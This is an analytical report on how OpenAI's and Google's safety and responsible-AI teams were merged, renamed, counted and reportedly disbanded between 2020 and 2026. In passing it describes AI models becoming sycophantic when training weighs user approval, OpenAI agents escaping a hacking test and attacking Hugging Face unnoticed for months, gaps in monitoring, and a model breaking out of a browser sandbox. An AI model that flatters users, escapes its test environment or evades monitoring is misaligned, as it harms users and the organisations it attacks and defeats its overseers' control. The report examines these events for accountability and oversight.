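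Policy research is harder to follow because work on users' mental health has moved between job titles. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. In 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers studied emotional dependence with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 2025 Vallone's team worked on it. A count of policy researchers would have included the people doing this work in 2020 but not in 2025. Judging by its list of subjects, Model Policy is now responsible for the part of this research that becomes rules for models.

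Research on AI's economic effects went to OpenAI's economists, the group that AGI Readiness's economists were due to join. Tom Cunningham, one of OpenAI's economists, left in September 2025. In a farewell message quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), he complained of a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as "an informal promotional entity for OpenAI". If he was right, a task count would record some hours as research on AI's risks when the work was closer to marketing.

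More people in related jobs left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) named Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year.

### Influence on training and the pull of user approval

The argument for the merger rests on how post-training works. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, where the score for each new answer combines signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Jang said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback, according to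 Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Flattery wins once *w* is above two-sevenths, or about 29%, so raising the weight from 25% to 35% would switch training from favouring honesty to favouring flattery.

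Someone who wants to prevent sycophancy would rather help choose *w* than talk to the finished model a few days before launch. Jang had made a similar point before the merger, when she wrote that how "alive" a model feels depends a lot on decisions in post-training. The Next Web reported that Mark Chen used much the same reasoning for a wider reorganisation in July 2026, arguing that safety staff inside research have a say in a model from the start. However, the team had some influence even without a merger. It contributed to GPT-5, which came out in the same month as the memo and which OpenAI said was less sycophantic than its predecessor.

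The argument against the merger is that people in post-training also have to make models that users like. Many users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and made GPT-5 friendlier, which it said did not make the model more sycophantic. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager with that goal has a reason to prefer a higher *w*.

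OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits can be a sign of usefulness, but people also return when they are hooked, and the visits alone don't distinguish the two. In OpenAI's research with MIT, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but the finding is still a reason to be careful with "continued use" as a guide for training.

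Keeping the team separate would not have solved this alone, since Model Behavior was separate in April 2025 and OpenAI still gave user metrics more weight than the team's judgement. It matters more who can refuse a launch. After the April failure, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good, but it did not say who would decide. Post-training managers would be judging their own model if the decision were theirs. If Safety Systems decided instead, the former Model Behavior staff could work on training while someone outside their reporting line judged whether the model was fit to release.

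## OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and the word "safely" in its mission statement

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team seems to have spent most of its time explaining and promoting the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, though its name sounds like that of a group of alignment researchers. This is roughly the reverse of Model Behavior, which did some safety work under a name that did not suggest it.

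Altman announced Joshua Achiam as the team's leader on 25 September 2024, the day Murati, McGrew and another senior researcher said they were leaving. Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and become a safety researcher. Altman told staff that Achiam would report directly to him and work across the company to get its parts and its culture ready to succeed at the mission.

The team lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had closed it "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist". A spokesperson put the team's size at six or seven, perhaps because it was unclear whether to count Achiam. According to the AI news site Data Phoenix, OpenAI said the members were doing similar work in new roles, which it did not name, and called the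 change a routine reorganisation.

### Two descriptions of one team

Platformer wrote that OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission. OpenAI has described the team similarly. According to Data Phoenix, the company called it "a support function" whose job was to help staff and the public understand the mission and AI's effects. Achiam's speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recording of his talk, describes him as supporting the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission".

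Other outlets described a research team. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reported that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that the team communicated the company's goals but also had to make sure that AGI would follow human intent in "adversarial or high-stakes scenarios".

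The research version closely matches a job advertisement for a different team. *Researcher, Alignment* describes OpenAI's Alignment team as dedicated to making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", including in situations that are "adversarial or high-stakes". OpenAI was already using this text on 16 September 2024, nine days before Altman announced Achiam's new job. It was still recruiting for the Alignment team in June 2026, four months after the news that Mission Alignment had closed. Most likely, someone looking up OpenAI's alignment work found the advertisement and took it for a description of Achiam's team, and others copied the mistake.

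TechCrunch may have made this mistake and then corrected it. dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, describes a team that helped employees and the public understand the mission, while other early reports describe a research team. TechCrunch may have revised its opening between these reports, or the reporters may have relied on different sentences from the same article.

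The Next Web's description of the team as Superalignment's successor does not fit the dates. Superalignment had been disbanded four months before Altman announced Achiam's new job, and its remaining researchers were already in other groups. Both teams had "alignment" in their names, but there is no sign that Achiam's team took over any of Superalignment's experiments.

### How far it was a safety team

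Part of the team's work could reasonably be counted as safety. In his talk, Achiam listed three subjects he had focused on as head of Mission Alignment: how AI might affect international security, how charities could use it to help people, and what "novel classes of risks" might fall outside current safety frameworks. The third is safety work by almost any definition, and some of the first probably is too.

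Achiam also defended a broad idea of safety. He said he had come to think over the years that some questions about what is safe have no technical answer, because society has to negotiate which risks it will accept. On that view, talking to the public about AI is part of safety work. But OpenAI's press officers and lobbyists also talk to the public about AI, so counting Mission Alignment as safety staff for this reason would mean counting them too.

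None of these accounts mentions the team testing models, running experiments or helping decide on releases, although a leader who reported to Altman could presumably raise objections. On this evidence, it was a communications and culture team whose leader spent some of his time on AI risk. Counting by team name would give seven safety staff, while counting by stated purpose would give none. If Achiam spent a third of his time on new risks and the other six spent none, counting by time spent on safety tasks would give 0.3 full-time equivalents (FTE). If all seven spent a third, it would give 2.3 FTE. These shares are invented, but they suggest how much a count of seven could overstate the team's safety work.

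Including the Mission Alignment team affects lists of closures more than headcounts. The longest reasonable list of dissolved OpenAI safety teams has five entries: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, Model Behavior in August 2025, Mission Alignment by February 2026, and Preparedness at the end of July 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records the last as a dissolution, which OpenAI disputes. On that list, closures come an average of six or seven months apart, which looks like a steady policy.

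Without Mission Alignment, there are four closures, and none for nearly a year after August 2025. Also excluding AGI Readiness, as mainly a policy team, and Model Behavior, as partly a product team, leaves Superalignment and the disputed case of Preparedness. Each of these lists can be defended, but only if whoever compiles it states the rule for inclusion and applies it to every team. A list that includes Mission Alignment because of its name should not also include Model Behavior, whose name doesn't refer to safety.

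### Achiam as chief futurist

Achiam's new job overlapped a good deal with his old one. He wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, published in the newsletter of OpenAI's Global Affairs department, that he would support the mission by studying how the world will change in response to AI. One colleague joined him, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community. Their first paper, written with others at OpenAI, was about international security, one of Achiam's subjects at Mission Alignment. As OpenAI's head of national security policy summarised it, the paper's argument was that forecasts of AI's effect on security differ so widely that the uncertainty is itself a source of strategic risk.

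He also planned to study what happens when some countries can let AI think for much longer than others can. In the talk he compared this to chess, where a program that looks ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that looks five ahead. A country with more computing power might similarly get better strategic advice, and rivals might see that as a threat. This is research on the risks of AI, but it has little to do with whether OpenAI's next model is safe to release. He described himself as a participant in internal discussions of that question, who would "give my two cents" and argue for the public interest.

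On 8 July 2026, Achiam announced that he would leave on the 24th, less than six months after taking the job (Qin, 2026, *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*). He gave no particular reason beyond saying that he had been thinking about it for a long time and that people could now also work for the mission outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI had not said whether anyone would replace him.

Axios later included his exit in a "spate of departures" from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. By then he was a futurist with one known colleague, and his previous team had mostly done communications. His years as a safety researcher are a better reason than either job to count him as a loss of safety staff, but a tally that includes both the closure of Mission Alignment in February and his departure in July counts him twice.

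### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits are held to account, noticed in OpenAI's tax filings that the company had dropped the word "safely" from its mission. In his view, this change and the end of the Mission Alignment team "explicitly signal" that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products.

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, like other tax-exempt organisations in the United States, files a yearly return called Form 990, which begins with the organisation's mission or most significant activities. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, signed on 13 November 2024, gave its mission as building "general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity" and described the organisation as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A second sentence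 gave the goal of developing and responsibly deploying "safe AI technology". The return for 2024, signed on 17 November 2025, dropped all of this wording and gave the mission only as to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

The word "safely" had not been in the mission statement long. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in every tax return from 2016 onwards. The table shows the parts about safety.

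| Tax year | What the mission included about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | Helping the world "build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | Developing and responsibly deploying safe AI technology itself |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Nothing |

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the wordings the article quotes include it only in 2022 and 2023. The broader point still holds, because every filing before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form.

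Gioino also quoted OpenAI as saying that it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits, and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The quotation is undated and may refer to an earlier change. OpenAI's charter had given the mission in nearly the short form since 2018, while its tax returns used a longer version for years. OpenAI also used similar short wording in a job advertisement for a press officer by April 2025, seven months before it signed the new return.

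Bringing the two into line is a plausible explanation, but it does not rule out Ebrahim's. OpenAI signed the new tax return weeks after its October 2025 restructuring, which left the nonprofit with about 26% of a business whose other shareholders expect a profit. That is an obvious reason to delete the words about financial return, but not to delete "safely", which the company could have kept without losing anything.

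### What the wording can show about staff

The tax returns contain almost no information about safety staff, and would not change if the number of safety researchers doubled or halved. The nonprofit that files the returns reported two employees in 2023 and one in 2024, because nearly everyone at OpenAI works for its operating companies.

The mission statement also did not change when the safety teams closed. OpenAI shut down both Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024, but the return it signed three weeks after Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness still had "safely" in the mission. Anyone using the wording to track staffing would have missed both closures, then been alarmed when the word was gone from a return signed a year later.

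Safety still appears elsewhere in the 2024 return. Under its achievements for the year, OpenAI listed the Safety and Security Committee, research on training models to reason about written safety rules, and two papers on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The old phrase about AI that "safely benefits humanity" also appears in the passage about the committee. OpenAI chose which activities to list and gave no hours or staff numbers, so the list is weak evidence that the work was well resourced, but it does show that the work did not stop when the mission changed.

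OpenAI also continued to recruit for its Alignment team. A job listing online in June 2026, *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, was for someone to take on safety priorities that had no other owner. At about the same time, OpenAI was advertising for another team, which trains models to admit their own shortcomings after giving an answer. In a policy document of 3 June 2026, OpenAI kept the short mission and addressed new risks under "Resilience", one of five separate principles.

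The wording matters more for who can be held responsible. Willison notes that the IRS can use the stated mission to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose. Under the restructuring agreement, according to Ebrahim, the for-profit company's board must also consider only the mission, and not money, when deciding safety and security questions, and the Safety and Security Committee may be able to halt a release. A director who wanted to delay a model could once have cited the word "safely". Now the director would have to argue that the delay benefits humanity, and a colleague could reply that an early release benefits more people sooner.

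Ebrahim concludes that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it, especially since all but one of the directors sit on both boards. This argument is stronger than his claim about the company's priorities because it depends only on the missions' wording and the legal structure. It concerns the power to stop a release, which can weaken even as the number of safety staff grows.

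## OpenAI's Safety Systems and Preparedness teams in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put Safety Systems, its main safety department, under a vice president of research. About three weeks later, according to the Financial Times, the company disbanded the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems and its next model turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking, so it mattered who could hold back a release.

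### The July merger

Wired reported the merger on 10 July in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), which described a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen wrote that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told colleagues that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of the department, reporting to Glaese.

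Wired also reported Chen's reasons. In the memo, he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement to the magazine, he said that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* later quoted the statement as if it came from the memo.

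These are different arguments. A single manager can more easily schedule training and testing together, but the time saved could allow longer tests or quicker launches. Only the statement to the press suggests that safety staff would gain influence.

The reporting line changed, but Safety Systems still exists under that name and has its own head. Heidecke's was the only departure that Zeff tied to the reorganisation. In the remarks quoted, Chen did not say that the safety teams had gained or lost the power to refuse a launch. Critics mentioned by The Next Web expect a safety team inside research to have less leverage over a product, an objection that applies to any merger of this kind.

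Glaese's double role may also matter under the EU's Code of Practice, which recommends that large companies keep systemic-risk monitoring separate from research. OpenAI could still comply by assigning the monitoring to someone else or by showing that a different arrangement works.

Her new title could mislead anyone counting safety staff. The number of people in units called "safety" would be the same before and after the merger, but the number working under an executive with "safety" in their title would rise, because it would now include the researchers who already worked for her.

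The memo did not describe every change under way. In August, Axios relayed another Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in "a messy reorganization". Gizmodo remarked on the frequent turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to clear obstacles to the company's products.

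### What the Preparedness team did

Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to check OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks before release, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The team also designed ways to contain those risks. It followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which lists the dangerous abilities the company measures and the steps it must take when a model reaches a given level of ability.

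The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up a new kind of route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

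A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

The Preparedness team supplied the evidence, but under the framework other people made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the outcome. TNW wrote that under the old structure "a named team owned that call", which overstates what the Preparedness team could do, at least from April 2025. If OpenAI did close the team, the same people kept the formal power to stop a model, but the advisory group might have had weaker evidence and not heard about some risks.

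The team had also been unstable for years. OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. Candela left the post in the spring of 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. That April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

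That was sixteen months before the argument over whether OpenAI had split the team up. In February 2026, the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. It may have rebuilt the team around him, or he may have led work done by people on other teams. A researcher trying to date when Preparedness stopped being a single team could therefore choose April 2025 or July 2026, or accept OpenAI's view that there is no such date.

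### How a revised framework changes the count

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed which risks counted as preparedness. Under the first version, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Under the revision, it tracked three and listed several others as Research Categories, meaning risks it was still learning to define and measure.

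For a risk to be tracked, the harm now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" meant that people could not already cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It sets a much lower threshold for harm, which includes the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It also covers some of the risks the company had stopped tracking a year earlier.

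| Risk | First version, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 | Legal framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Covered |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Outside the framework | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
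| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked | Covered, within loss of control |
| AI that acts alone for long periods or copies itself | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research | Covered, within loss of control |

Suppose that in 2024 twelve people tested models, three for each of the four original categories. One of the three weapons specialists worked on nuclear and radiological threats, and one of the three autonomy specialists worked on AI that improves itself. After the revision, six of the twelve worked on tracked risks, three on research categories, and three on persuasion, which the framework no longer covered.

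Twelve preparedness staff could have done the same work throughout while the count of them changed. It would have been twelve before the revision, and afterwards nine if research categories counted or six if they did not. Under the legal framework's categories, it would have been twelve again.

Some of the changes may have affected the work itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. This was only a reclassification if the same tests continued under those headings, but the work changed too if OpenAI stopped measuring how persuasive its models were and only looked for abuse after release.

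Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the case for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He pointed to the old Critical level, which described content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. That ability would seem to meet the severity test easily, although it might fail the test for immediate or irreversible harm.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had previously promised to test versions trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering, because a model may have dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. Dropping those tests would reduce the hours spent on preparedness without removing a category or a job title. Overall, Adler was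 happy that OpenAI had updated the framework.

The revision also added work on the risk that a misaligned model could do damage while only OpenAI's own staff were using it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post comparing the two versions, welcomes this addition but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate. Anyone who checks that risk is now doing preparedness work, including security engineers who may never have belonged to the Preparedness team.

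OpenAI has chosen the 2026 document as the framework to which California's disclosure rule applies. The company could therefore probably make another change of this kind, such as redefining its preparedness work in the older document, without having to disclose it under the rule.

### The argument over "disbanded"

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biological risk and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. After other outlets repeated the story, OpenAI sent several of them the same reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

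Engadget apologised for inaccurate information, and its article now has the headline *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). TNW put OpenAI's denial at the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment, but left the rest unchanged. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

The two accounts agree on these facts:

- OpenAI still does preparedness work.
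- Different senior people are responsible for different subjects, including biological risk and hacking.
- Scandinaro no longer heads the team.

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree over whether the Preparedness team was "disbanded". They may only be using the word differently, since a team with several subject leaders and no overall head could be called either a team with a flat structure or a former team. But they may also disagree about the facts. The Financial Times placed the leaders in existing teams, while OpenAI spoke as though they were still in a Preparedness team. The team count has not changed if the testers still share a unit and a budget, but it has fallen to zero if they have moved into separate groups. Neither side said how many people the team had, so outsiders could not quantify the change even if they knew which account was right.

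The examples OpenAI gave in its reply were exactly the three Tracked Categories of the 2025 framework. It did not mention nuclear risk, persuasion or self-copying AI. OpenAI may have people working on all of these, but its choice of examples suggests that by 2026 it was also using the framework's list to organise its staff.

OpenAI's reply is also relevant to how independent the testers are. TNW wrote that decisions about critical risks now rested with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". If the subject leaders report to the head of safety, that claim is wrong, or at least incomplete. But Jain reports to Glaese, so the testers' reporting line still reaches a research executive two steps up.

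Scandinaro's move is the clearest change. According to O'Brien's article in The Verge, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, he had run the team for about five months and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. Engadget understood that his departure as head was "the only change to the team". Self-improvement is one of the framework's tracked risks, so his new job still counts as preparedness work on most definitions. It is unclear whether he is the self-improvement leader whom OpenAI mentioned. If he is, he now runs a third of the programme he used to lead.

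OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. Greg Brockman, its president, said that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company also described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, at a time when Altman had asked employees to give up "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. These aims are compatible, but only Brockman's explanation implies that safety would get at least as much attention as before.

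### What the August slowdown can show

Some weeks before the reported closure, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August, after the reported closure, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its next major model, and would slow the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

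OpenAI described several decisions to slow down, which news reports tended to treat as one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. From 7 August it also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

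On 1 September the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. Glaese briefed reporters on the finding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Glaese was also a head of research at the time.

OpenAI spotted a dangerous ability in Astra, announced it and slowed down within about a week of the reported restructuring. That is evidence that the process still worked, but Astra was an easy case, and even a weakened safety staff would probably have raised the alarm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. In a newer test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying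 computer. The thresholds were also at least sixteen months old by then, and people who had worked under Scandinaro may have designed many of the tests. A borderline model with a fixed launch date would be a harder test of the new structure.

The framework also left OpenAI some room for interpretation, since OpenAI alone judged whether a model was Critical and whether its safeguards were sufficient. It required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under its new controls. On 7 August it had not yet concluded that the model was Critical, and it may have regarded those controls as meeting the standard.

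OpenAI's models attacked another company while its catastrophic-risk team still had its own name and head, and TNW reported that the attack went on for months before anyone noticed. OpenAI later admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools, a gap the old structure had not closed. Critics can say that OpenAI broke up the team just after the attack, but the order of events doesn't show whether a single team would have helped to prevent the next failure.

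The sequence therefore doesn't establish whether any harm was done. OpenAI might have slowed Astra because its safety staff had gained influence within research, because the framework all but required it, or because another break-in so soon after the first would have been disastrous for a company about to sell shares. OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision, although under the framework its leadership had the final say.

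There is better evidence that the amount of safety work rose that summer. OpenAI rebuilt the environments in which it trains and tests models, and it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, members of the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

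OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking in its tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. These figures cover only part of the risk, but they still required people to work on safety. If the Financial Times was right, a count of Preparedness staff would have fallen to zero just as OpenAI was putting unusual effort into the risks the team was set up to manage.

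### Different lists of dissolved teams

Most reports on these events included a short history of the safety teams that OpenAI had already closed, but these histories differ. The table shows which teams each of five articles treats as dissolved. The first two articles came out in July, before the news about Preparedness. TNW is the current name of The Next Web, so the second and third rows come from the same outlet.

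| Article | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Preparedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo, July | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet reported | 2 |
| The Next Web, July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet reported | 3 |
| TNW, August | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| O’Brien, August | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| CTech, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, but it would have been the fourth according to TNW's own list from the month before. Gizmodo counted two because it recorded Miles Brundage's departure from AGI Readiness but not the end of his team. CTech named two earlier teams and left out Superalignment, the best known of the closures, though it said only that the earlier teams "included" those two. The articles that count three use three different sets of teams.

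Together the five articles name four teams. Model Behavior, which none of the articles mentions, would be a fifth. If OpenAI's denial is correct, Preparedness should be removed from every list that includes it. The OECD's entry on the closure, which has an AI-generated summary, does not mention the denial, so the closure appears undisputed there.

None of these totals can be converted into a headcount. Superalignment had about 25 members left when it closed and Mission Alignment had six or seven, but there is no public figure for AGI Readiness or Preparedness. Many members of all four teams stayed at OpenAI, and some may have then joined another team on the list.

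## Google's responsible-AI teams, 2021 to 2026

In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, which builds the Gemini models. In August 2026, it decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Both times, Google said the move would strengthen its safety work.

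The table also includes two earlier reorganisations.

| Date | Unit | Size | Old home | New home | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Responsible AI research, under Marian Croak | About 100, with a promise in May of 200 | Separate teams across Google | One organisation within Google's research arm | To strengthen and expand the work |
| January 2024 | Responsible Innovation | About 30 | Compliance office in Global Affairs | About 90% to trust and safety, also in Global Affairs | To strengthen the work and extend it across the company |
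| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Not given | Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where models are built |
| August 2026 | AI responsibility team | About 90 | Google DeepMind | Global Affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

The team sizes are uncertain. Journalists reported the figures of 30 and 90, and the figure of 100 is inferred from a promise to double the staff to 200.

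### The promise of 200 researchers

In February 2021 Google brought its responsible AI teams together under Marian Croak, an engineering executive (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Croak acknowledged that the field had not agreed on its terms, and asked whose definition of fairness or safety to use. The choice of definition also affects whom a company counts as safety staff.

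The reorganisation came during a dispute over Google's Ethical AI team. Its two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had worked on a paper about the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. After a disagreement over the paper, Google dismissed Gebru and, months later, Mitchell. The company disputes this account.

Croak promised at a Wall Street Journal event in May 2021 that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and raise the group's budget, according to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* She gave no date or amount, and a Google representative had no more details on funding to share. One member of the team said she hadn't known about the plan before the announcement.

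Google had reason to want good news, because since the dismissals staff had resigned, job candidates had turned down interviews, and a leading AI ethics conference had suspended the company's sponsorship. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the 2018 staff walkouts at Google, said the company was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". If she was right, some of the new recruits would only replace people who had left.

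A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* reported that Google declined to say how much the staff or the budget had grown. Croak said the company was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI", which would be true of any increase, however small. Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened."

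Hanna knew her own team well but may not have seen all the hiring in the other teams under Croak. She left in February 2022, nine months after the promise, and her statement is fairly good evidence that the staff had not doubled by then. It can't show that Google broke its promise, because Croak had set no deadline.

It is also unclear who made up the first 100. In May 2021 Google said it had combined ten teams under Croak. A year later Tulsee Doshi, who led product for the new organisation, said it had started as five or six teams. Both may be right if Google counted small groups separately and Doshi did not. Doshi also said the organisation excluded product, legal and policy teams with related duties, and researchers who studied fairness in particular fields such as image recognition. The accessibility team had moved out to another part of the company. An outsider therefore could not tell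 from the total whether Google had reached 200 by hiring 100 researchers or by putting more of its existing staff under Croak.

A bigger staff would not have had more authority over products either. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the division, told Tech Brew that groups such as Search, Ads and YouTube did not have to get ethics reviews from it. Its researchers had to persuade product teams that a review would make the product better, and if they failed, the product went ahead without one. Lemoine said a few teams, including YouTube's, did ask for reviews, and he thought Google was heading in the right direction. But Dylan Baker, an engineer who had left with Hanna, said that more money for the team was "not changing the power dynamics at all".

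Later mergers made the promise even harder to check. In April 2023 Google combined Brain, a research group within Google Research, with DeepMind (Fortune, 2023). Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, then moved to DeepMind a year later. Some of the 90 people on DeepMind's responsibility team in 2026 may once have worked for Croak. To test her promise now, someone would have to trace her researchers through these moves and separate new recruits from people who had only changed managers. The 200 was a target and the 90 is the size of a different team, so the difference between them should not be reported as a 55% fall.

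### The split of Responsible Innovation

Google's Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, checked that the company's projects followed its AI Principles, its published commitments on how it would develop and use AI. In January 2024 the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and Google split the team.

Wired first reported that Google had split up its responsible AI innovation team, according to a catalogue entry in the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Other outlets then retold the story, including BTW Media in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* and Digital Watch in *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Both say that 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, but if both relied on Wired, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

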